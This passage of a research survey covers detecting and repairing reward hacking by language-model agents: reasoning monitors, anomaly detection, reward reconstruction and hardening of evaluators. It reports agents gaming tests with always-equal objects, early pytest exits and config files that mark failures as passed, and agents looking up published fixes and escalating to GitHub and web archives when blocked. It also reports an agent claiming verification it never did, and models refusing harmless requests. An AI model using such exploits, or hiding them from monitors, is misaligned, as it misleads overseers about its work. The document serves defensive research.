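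The shortened-reasoning test can also help find an unknown loophole. In an experiment where only about a quarter of the problems contained leaked answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by the area under their curves. They gave both groups to a language model, which correctly identified the leaked problem numbers as the loophole. It failed when they sorted the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

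However, a model can reach the answer early without exploiting a loophole. It may guess correctly on a multiple-choice question, or keep writing long after it has solved an easy problem. The test can also miss an exploit that takes a lot of working, because the reward then comes late. If the original model already used the loophole, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss some exploits. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) also treats early commitment to an answer as a sign of a shortcut, so it probably has some of the same problems.

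False alarms may become more common as models improve. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong maths student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model could earn its reward early on problems within that range without using a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring how much the area rises on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested this.

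### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a language model to monitor agents, as UK AISI does, is now common. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring with and without the agents' reasoning to find out how much the reasoning helps.

The researchers began with 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks for agents that use a command line. They told agents to look for ways to pass each task's tests without solving it as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. After further trials on the most promising candidates, they confirmed loopholes in 331 tasks. The final dataset contains 3,632 exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, along with 2,352 honest solutions.

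GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor and gave each record a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the honest solutions, and compared three versions of each exploit.

| What the monitor read | Exploits caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and original reasoning | 82% | 96.8% |
| Actions and reasoning with open mentions of the exploit removed | 62% | 94.7% |
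| Actions and their results only | 44% | 91.7% |

The AUROC falls by only about five points from the top row to the bottom, but the share of exploits caught falls by almost half. Open mentions account for about half of that loss. The rest of the reasoning also helped the monitor, perhaps because it showed what the agent was trying to do. The loss also varied between agents. Without the reasoning, the AUROC was 95% for GPT-5.4's exploits but 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

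The 82% figure may overstate how well the monitor would perform in ordinary use. The agents had instructions to look for exploits, so they had little reason not to discuss them. An agent that comes across a loophole during normal work may write less about it, as the agents in UK AISI's tests often did. The monitor's performance might then be closer to the results in the lower rows of the table.

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make the reasoning less informative.

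There is still a good case for reading a model's reasoning, because it often already exists and a monitor that can see it catches many exploits that it would miss from the actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that all known methods of overseeing AI systems let some misbehaviour through, and recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside the other methods.

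Even rare mentions can reveal a loophole, because people who find one clear mention know where to look in all the other runs. In Turpin and colleagues' experiments, the model with no special preparation mentioned the cue in 11% of its exploits. If mentions occur independently at that rate, reading 20 exploits gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. At the 1% rate of the model trained to ignore cues, the chance is only 18%. Mentions are much less useful for judging whether a particular run was honest, since at either rate the reasoning doesn't mention the cue in most exploits.

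This case may weaken as models change. In UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor agents. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

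## Explaining a high score from inside the model

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a reviewer can look at the model's internal calculations. A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone with its weights can record the intermediate results, called activations, even if the model writes nothing about an exploit. But there are far too many activations to read, so researchers need a way to find the ones that show how the model earned its score.

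### A diamond that only appears to be safe

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on theory. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, illustrates the proposal with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show under any plan for guarding it. An optimiser then searches for a plan under which the cameras show the diamond in place. The plan it finds might protect the diamond, or it might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. All these plans get the same score. Researchers use the term "measurement tampering" for solutions that corrupt the measurements meant to show success.

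Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to tell these plans apart in four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond on camera in those cases.
3. When the model makes the same prediction for a new plan, check whether the same explanation applies.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

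In the trusted cases, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same between frames. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The arrangement of atoms changed, so the explanation doesn't apply.

This method is attractive for finding unknown loopholes because nobody has to think of fake diamonds in advance. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method can treat an ordinary-looking plan as suspect if the model reaches its prediction in an unusual way.

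### An explanation that falls short of a proof

ARC wants an argument that accounts for a pattern but that new information could overturn. This is weaker than a proof, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove, for example, that a large model's weights make it predict stable objects. Suppose an output is 1 only when two internal signals are both on, and each signal is on half the time. If nothing is known to connect the signals, a reasonable estimate is that the output is 1 a quarter of the time. If it is actually 1 half the time, the argument is missing something, perhaps an input that both signals share, which a good explanation would include.

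An explanation may also contain several mechanisms, and reviewers may not know which are legitimate. The table gives hypothetical shares of the trusted cases for two vaults.

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.1% |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Someone has altered the camera | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Suppose the reviewers are confident that bad mechanisms account for at most 1% of trusted cases. Under ARC's procedure, they consider every set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of these cases. If any such set fails to explain a new case, they raise an alarm.

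In vault A, every set that covers 99% includes the guard, but one of them leaves out the altered camera. So a case in which the guard stops a thief passes, while a case with an altered camera raises an alarm. In vault B, the absence of thieves covers 99.1% by itself, so a case in which the guard stops a thief also raises an alarm. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.45% would fix this, but the reviewers would need to be more certain that their trusted cases were clean.

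### Harmless reasons and inseparable causes

If the trusted cases contain no attempted thefts, changing the limit doesn't help, because a clever new defence would raise the same alarm as an altered camera. Christiano considers this much more severe than the false alarms in vault B. It matters for optimisation in general, because people often use an optimiser hoping it will find something they haven't seen before.

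Another difficulty is that some causes always occur together. In the trusted cases, the diamond is in the vault, its light reaches the lens, and its image appears in the recording. With only one camera, nothing in these cases indicates which of the three facts people care about. In *Pong*, it was similarly hard to tell whether the agent followed the ball or the opponent's paddle.

ARC suggests addressing both problems with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a guard saves the diamond, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, whereas when a thief fakes both readings, they agree because of the thief. A method could therefore look for the earliest cause that the two readings share. ARC postponed work on this until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

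Even two clearly different causes might be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes if, for a randomly chosen smaller number a, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do rare non-primes called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. Someone using the test to search for a prime with a rare extra property could get a Carmichael number instead.

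A better test exists in this case. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. However, there is no obvious way to get to it from the Fermat test, and for many years mathematicians had only the Fermat test.

ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

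### Models with two ways of answering

Researchers have tested parts of the idea on language models. In 2023 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a benchmark of four text datasets for detecting measurement tampering. In each dataset, a detector had to distinguish cases where the measurements correctly indicated a good outcome from cases where they had been tampered with. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

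Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models on 12 datasets. According to the *MAD research update* from their research group, EleutherAI, the models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and followed a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. An anomaly detector that used the models' activations flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 94%.

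Later work was less encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many detectors on quirky models. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and ways to evaluate them.

These experiments test only part of ARC's proposal. The detectors measure how much a model's activations differ from those in trusted cases, without first explaining the trusted cases. They can detect that something has changed, but a person still has to find out what. The quirky models also make the task somewhat artificial, because a name in the prompt determines which method the model uses.

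### ARC's change of direction

ARC has turned to the narrower problem of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights and an explanation of its structure. The goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025), is an estimate at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

The post gives an example of how an explanation could help. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

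The goal had a loophole because an explanation could contain only the correct average, which an algorithm could then copy. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to give accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC expects these explanations to be in a formal language, and possibly as long and unreadable as the network itself. An algorithm would use them, and people would see only its estimates. So even if ARC succeeds, a reviewer might learn that a model got its score in the wrong way without learning what the model did.

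David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that anyone could decide which facts about a network need an explanation. ARC was then willing to accept some facts as given, such as a chess model's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns. But if that needs no explanation, "the model tells the truth" might not need one either, and an explanation that assumed it could hide the problem reviewers are looking for. In a 2026 reply, Christiano wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. This clearer but more ambitious plan takes as given only facts about the outside world, which the data supply.

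Progress so far is on networks far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters or more. *AlgZoo*, a post about ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, says that matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the original idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would cure reward hacking if it worked. But nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

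### Reconstructing the reward

Existing methods for language models aim for less than a full explanation. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work out what a model learned to pursue by comparing its answers before and after reinforcement learning. Their method needs only samples from the two versions of the language model, not access to the reward model used in training, which is a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

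The usual theory of this training says that, apart from a scaling constant,

P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × exp(R(y)),

where P is the probability of an answer y and R is its reward. Suppose training raises the probability of a long, padded answer from 10% to 40% and leaves that of a concise answer at 20%. The padded answer's probability has quadrupled, so its reward must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

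Answers are too varied to list with their probabilities, so the researchers train a new network to estimate R. They show it one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and it learns to give the trained model's answer the highest reward.

They then split this reward into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder. A single activation in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a set of activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People or language models can name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In IR³, the final reward is a weighted sum of the activations, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to the reward.

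One method for finding the features responsible for an exploit compares each feature's average contribution on known exploits with its average over the autoencoder's training data. It divides the difference by the standard deviation and flags features with a positive contribution and a result above 2. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

| Feature | Average on exploits | Usual average | Standard deviation | Result |
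|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restates the question | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Adds needless caveats | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Answering the question contributes the most to the reward, but the method doesn't flag it because it contributes nearly as much to the rewards of other answers. The method does flag restating the question and adding caveats.

The method flagged 22 features in real models that had learned to write long answers. GPT-4o described the pattern in the passages that activated each feature. The features fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. In models that refused harmless requests, 19 flagged features fell into three groups: stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. A reviewer can use these descriptions to explain a high score.

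Beigi and colleagues also used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect exploits. They compared it with the score the model was trained to maximise and with a simple rule for each kind of exploit, such as one based on answer length. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Exploit | Training score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test with a known true reward | 72% | 58% | 91% |
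| Padded answers | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 71% | 63% | 86% |

The flagged features did best each time, though answer length alone was a fairly good sign of padding. The comparison somewhat favours IR³, because it starts with about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit. The researchers acknowledge that this limits its use for unexpected exploits. IR³ can identify the features a known exploit depends on, but someone has to notice the exploit first.

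Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so whether the reconstructed reward is faithful to the real one is a separate question. For five known reward models, the rank correlation between the two rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. (The figure in the paper's introduction, 0.89 or more for all five, contradicts its results.) When the researchers trained a new model on the reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two models were hard to tell apart.

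Plain imitation of the trained model's answers won 38.5% of comparisons, IR³'s reconstructed reward won 48.1%, and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, won 49.6%. DPO therefore reproduced the trained model's behaviour slightly better than IR³, but it doesn't produce a separate reward that a reviewer can split into features.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues look for exploits without first labelling a set of them. Their method uses the gradient for each response, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely.

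A toy model with two weights shows why this could help. One weight controls how strongly a leaked answer affects the output, and the other does the same for the model's own calculation. If only the leaked answer is available, changing the calculation's weight makes no difference, so the gradient points along (1, 0), whereas it points along (0, 1) if only the calculation is available. The two gradients are at right angles even if both routes produce the same answer, such as 48.

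A real model's gradient has one number for each weight, so the researchers reduce it to a list of far fewer numbers, called a fingerprint. They choose the five layers that change the activations most, add small sets of trainable weights there, and calculate the gradient for those weights only. They then compress this gradient with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between fingerprints, and scale every fingerprint to the same length.

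Next, they sort the fingerprints into two groups and inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each. In the experiments, strong language models stood in for the expert who would do this, without being told what the loophole was. They decided which group contained the exploits. Every other response then gets a score based on its distance from the two centres. If d₁ is its squared distance from the exploit group and d₂ its squared distance from the other group, the score is

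exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)].

A response with d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 1.2 scores 0.73, so it is more likely to be an exploit than not.

The method's F1 score was about 80% on both logic questions and code. On maths problems, grouping responses by their text or activations did worse than the method at most stages of training, as did a classifier trained on labelled activations. The exploits and honest responses did not clearly differ in length, which suggests that the fingerprints captured something less superficial than length.

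The method struggled once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because the sorting tends to produce groups of more equal size. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that early detection matters more because people can still intervene. But a reviewer who checks a model only at the end of training would face this sorting problem.

A fingerprint provides only a warning, because its numbers have no individual meaning and a high score doesn't show whether the model copied a leaked answer or guessed. Someone has to read the responses in the exploit group to find out. The method still helps with explanation because it puts similar exploits together, as grouping heat maps did for the source tags on horse pictures.

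*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) combines a similar idea with ARC's trusted cases. It uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly two outputs depend on the same weights. The method treats a new output as anomalous if it has little such overlap with the trusted ones. Its warning also comes without a readable reason.

### A monitor built before the exploit appears

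A monitor trained on a model's own exploits can't be ready until the model has started to use them. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether they could build a monitor before then.

The researchers began with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that almost never exploited the tests in a particular coding environment. A separate language model wrote examples of three behaviours: exploiting the tests, considering an exploit but solving the problem honestly, and solving the problem without considering an exploit. The researchers fed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a monitor on the resulting activations. The monitor compresses the activations at each point in the text into a short summary, learns to predict the next summary from the current one, and gives each point a score for reward hacking.

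They then tested the unchanged monitor on a version of the model that had learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning. On 553 of the model's responses, the monitor distinguished exploit text from other text with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged every response that used an exploit, as well as 14 that the labelling rules had classed as honest. Ten of those 14 contained passages about exploits. In one, the model had decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code.

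Another version of the monitor learned without labels for exploits. The researchers sorted its summaries into groups, and a language model named each group after reading the matching passages. In one response, the model worked on a problem about sums of numbers, checked some examples, started reasoning about the evaluator, and then wrote an object that would count as equal to any answer. The sequence of groups followed these stages, which is closer to an explanation than a single suspicion score because a reviewer could see where the solution turned into an exploit.

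However, the researchers knew which kinds of exploit to prepare for. The exploits were also visible in the model's text, since a language model had found the relevant passages by reading them. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor would find an exploit that isn't visible in the text.

### When internal evidence adds little

Some researchers have tried to design models whose internal steps are easier to inspect. In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) divided a small GPT-2-style model into a planner that sets goals, a coordinator that passes them on, and executors that carry them out. They trained it on 1,000 examples of human preferences and drew diagrams of how information moved between the parts.

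Finding where the model relied on a faulty reward didn't provide a dependable way to stop it from doing so. Hiding or reweighting some of the information passed between its parts reduced this reliance, but more invasive changes to its internal representations or gradients did not consistently prevent it from using the faulty reward.

The abstract also reports 34% less reward hacking when the planner divided tasks into 12 to 25 steps, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used only 50 test examples, with 25 or fewer for each type of failure, and acknowledge that the pattern might come from limits on the model's capacity. One of their diagrams also shows the risk of reward hacking being calculated from a consistency score, but that score is the same throughout the reported test results, so it can't distinguish an exploit from an honest answer.

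For larger models, a reviewer also needs to know whether internal evidence adds anything to what the text already shows. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and edited the prompts to find what caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the models' activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

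## Testing the suspected loophole and repairing the problem

Karvonen and colleagues checked predictions by editing prompts, and reviewers can check an explanation of a high score in a similar way. The explanation "this solution scores well because of X" predicts what will happen to the score when someone changes X.

### Three tests

Suppose a program should add up a list of numbers, and the evaluator checks whether its result equals the right total. The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passes every check. A reviewer who suspects the object can run three tests:

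1. Remove the suspected feature and see whether the score falls. If the program returns the plain number it calculated, and that number is wrong, it now fails.
2. Add the feature to a poor solution and see whether the score rises. A program that always answers 0 should fail almost every check, but it passes them all if it returns the same object.
3. Close the loophole and score the solution again. If the evaluator compares the answers as text, the object's rule for equality no longer matters.

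If removing the suspected feature lowers the score, that shows only that the score depends on the feature. A good sorting program also fails without its sorting step. The score may stay the same even when the suspicion is right, because a program with two exploits can lose one and still pass.

Adding the feature to a poor solution tells us more if the solution is so bad that the feature could not legitimately make it good. But some features affect the score only in combination with others, so an unchanged score doesn't rule them out. Lapuschkin and colleagues used both tests on the source tag in the horse pictures, and Delfosse and colleagues changed the opponent in *Pong*.

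Closing the loophole also shows how much it contributed to the score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the software company Cursor did this with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. According to a model's audit of the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successes. Cursor then hid each project's history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so the restrictions probably made the tasks little harder for an agent that wasn't looking up answers.

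Successes in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix accounted for about 55 points of its score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix. The fall in score therefore measures how much a model gained from the loophole, which can be much less than its frequency of use would suggest. Both figures are useful. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

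### A criterion with three parts

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied whether coding agents pick up exploits from each other's work. They needed a rule that could label submissions automatically. Their ordinary evaluator used pytest, a common testing tool, which loads files that the agent has written. They looked for three known ways to abuse this:

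- ending the test process early with a signal that means success
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything
- adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

The strict evaluator calls the program directly in a separate process, without pytest, and compares the returned value with the right answer as text. An early exit therefore leaves no value to compare, an object's own rule for equality has no effect, and the pytest configuration file never loads.

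Let D(s) be the set of known mechanisms in a submission s. Hu and colleagues count s as a confirmed exploit only if

D(s) is not empty, E_ordinary(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0,

where 1 means a pass and 0 a failure. These hypothetical submissions show why they need all three conditions.

| Submission | Contains a known mechanism | Passes the ordinary evaluator | Fails the strict evaluator | Confirmed exploit |
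|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program that ends the tests early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct program with a needless configuration file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong program with an exit command it never reaches | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Correct program whose output format the strict evaluator rejects | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong program with the test answers written into it | No | Yes | No | No |

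None of these checks is enough by itself. Searching for mechanisms would wrongly flag the needless configuration file and the exit command that never runs. The strict evaluator would fail the correct program with the unusual format, and the ordinary evaluator can pass wrong programs as well as correct ones.

The program in the last row is an exploit that the criterion misses. It contains none of the three mechanisms, and it passes the strict evaluator because both evaluators use the same test inputs. Hu and colleagues found that some of their models did this.

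The criterion could also wrongly flag a correct program that had both a needless configuration file and an unusual output format. Deleting the file would reveal the mistake, because the program would still pass the ordinary evaluator. Such cases seem to be rare, since the researchers inspected 400 confirmed exploits by hand, half of them early exits and half configuration files, and agreed with every label. This inspection didn't measure how many exploits the criterion missed.

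Strict tests can be badly wrong, so they are not enough on their own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details that the instructions don't mention. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

If a test checks too little, an agent can pass with faulty work without deliberately exploiting anything. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) distinguish such passes from deliberate exploitation. They examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and called a pass "unearned" if it didn't reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. They called an unearned pass a "violation" only if the record also showed a specific way of bypassing the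 evaluation or misrepresenting the work, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

In one violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of the right answer. The agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result beginning with those characters.

In another run, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The pass was unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent had tried to get round the requirement. A third agent fetched an article listing works of art but received only the introduction. It still reported that it had verified that a work was number 17 on the list. It had probably made this up, but there was no evidence in the record that the false claim was aimed at a weakness in the grader or had caused the pass.

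A violation is narrower than an exploit because it requires a deliberate choice. That condition can't apply to Sims's falling creatures, but for agents the distinction helps people choose a repair. The repair for the invented constant is to hide the partial answer. The repair for the misplaced tests is to check the file's location, or to give clearer instructions if the agent couldn't have known where to put them.

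Suspicious acts do not always affect the grade. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates such acts, like looking for solution files, from strategies meant to pass the checks without the intended repair. It counts an exploit as successful only if the agent also earned the award. Most of the merely suspicious acts had no effect on the outcome, so removing them would not have changed the score.

These judgments are hard even for people. Two members of Luo's team independently assigned one of the three labels to each of 39 runs, and they agreed on 31. The automated judges matched them on all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

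### Strange solutions that may be acceptable

People sometimes agree on how a solution works but disagree on whether it is a problem. Lehman and colleagues describe a project by Antoine Cully and others, who wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. In simulation, they varied how much of the time each foot touched the ground and evolved the fastest gait for each combination. They thought the robot couldn't walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait for that combination too. A video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

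The video shows how the robot walked, but whether anyone wanted that gait depends on what the robot is for. Walking on its elbows could be very useful if its feet are broken, but it would be a poor gait for a robot with a camera on its back.

Closing the loophole wouldn't answer the question either. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position, so the robot's feet may have touched the ground before it flipped over. If the simulation counted that contact, the robot might no longer meet the requirement, but it would still walk on its elbows.

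A robot arm in the same collection used a similar trick. Researchers disabled its gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push a box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly. Lehman and colleagues treat the elbow walk as a valid solution, but say that the forced grip undermined the experimenters' intent. Both robots got round a handicap, so the difference lies in what the researchers wanted to learn.

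Language-model agents raise the same question. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe an agent at the AI company Poolside that had to write a graphics program. The agent found a well-known program for a similar problem on the web and used it as inspiration. They decline to call this outright cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. For another benchmark, they added an instruction that banned looking up solutions to the specific task. Agents cheated less but didn't stop entirely, and the instruction made the rule clear enough to penalise them fairly for breaking it.

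### When a repair leaves another loophole

Peter Krcah's experiments with jumping creatures show why, once people agree that a solution is an exploit, it may not be enough to change the score so that this solution no longer does well.

Krcah first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. A tower that stands still scores nothing on this measure, but some tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high. Each had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and kicked its foot off the ground as it fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air.

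The table compares both scores with a third that Krcah could have used, which is the greatest height reached by whichever part of the creature is lowest at the time. The figures for the 70 cm creatures are illustrative.

| Score | 70 cm tower that stands still | 70 cm pole that somersaults | 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest centre of gravity | 35 cm | 60 cm | 14.5 cm |
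| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 0 cm | 70 cm | 7 cm |
| Greatest height of the lowest part at any moment | 0 cm | About 0 cm | 7 cm |

Krcah's correction stopped creatures from scoring by standing still, but it continued to reward height. It would have been true to say that the tower scored well because it stood still, but more useful for the repair to say that it scored well because it was tall. The third score requires the whole creature to leave the ground. It would not have prevented the exploit in Sims's simulation, where jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together and triggered a simulator error that sent them into the air.

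Charles Ofria had a similar problem with digital organisms that copy themselves. He was studying how they cope with harmful mutations, so he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

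Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism performs them with probability p, it escapes detection in one test with probability 1 − p and in n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Over five tests, only 3% of organisms with p = 0.5 would escape detection, compared with 59% of those with p = 0.1, so the organisms could evolve a lower p in response to more testing.

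The fix that finally worked tracked copying speeds along each family line and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. It measured speed where the organisms benefited from it, whereas both earlier versions had measured it somewhere else.

### Choosing a repair

The examples so far suggest four kinds of repair.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
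| Change the data | An entry is wrong, or the data contain an accidental pattern | Another pattern or copy of the answer remains | Presenting food and poison in random order |
| Add a constraint | People can state what they want to rule out | The optimiser moves to the next bad solution | Limiting the thickness of a lens |
| Change the evaluator | The score measures the wrong thing, or the solution can interfere with it | The new evaluator has its own loophole or rejects proper solutions | Krcah's new score for jumping |
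| Reject solutions by hand | Experts can recognise a fault but can't yet define it | The optimiser keeps producing similar solutions | A seismic expert rejecting piles of rocks |

When the data are at fault, correcting them is usually the cleanest repair because the objective can stay the same. A constraint is quick to add, but it may remove only one example of a larger problem, as Dantzig found when he limited the bouillon cubes in his diet model and the next solution relied on bran. Constraining the property that the bad solutions share is more likely to keep working than banning each solution separately.

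Rejecting solutions by hand is a reasonable start, since each rejection can help people state the missing requirement. It works less well as a permanent repair, because the optimiser doesn't learn from a rejection that doesn't affect its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one training run in which a model examined passing submissions and gave exploits a reward of zero, making rejection part of the objective. The developers also removed later project history from the data and graded the work in a separate environment.

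A reviewer deciding whether to reject a solution should probably not see its score first. When Hu and colleagues showed reviewing models that a submission had passed the ordinary evaluator, most of the models accepted more exploits. The reviewers that accepted almost no exploits also rejected some genuine solutions.

Some loopholes are hard to close without losing something useful. At Poolside, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 20 points over a weekend of training because the model was finding solutions in the projects' history. After the team removed the history, agents looked on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and package registries. Blocking all web access would have stopped this, but many tasks need the web, and the team wanted to measure agents' skill at searching for information.

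### Checking that proper solutions still pass

A repair could close every loophole by making the evaluator reject everything, including honest solutions. To prevent this, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use three language models in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One looks for an exploit, another changes the evaluator to block it, and the third attempts the task honestly. The change takes effect only if the honest attempt passes.

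On KernelBench, they saved time by replacing the honest attempts with one reference solution. The repairs blocked a standard way of submitting new kernels that the reference solution did not use. By the last round, every attack failed, but so did every honest attempt by the two models they tested. Relaxing two of the defences raised the two models' honest pass rates to 98% and 92%, and still no attack succeeded.

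Repairs can still block honest solutions, even when each repair is tested with a fresh honest attempt. On 77 tasks in Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, repairs cut the success rate of attacks from 39% to 17%, but the honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, a new check blocked programs that faked a successful calculation, but it also rejected legitimate programs that used a slightly different formula.

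In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added stricter safeguards. Each repair had to pass a review, accept known proper solutions, and accept a new honest attempt. Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate ended at 91.2% with all three safeguards and 71.2% without any of them.

### When to stop

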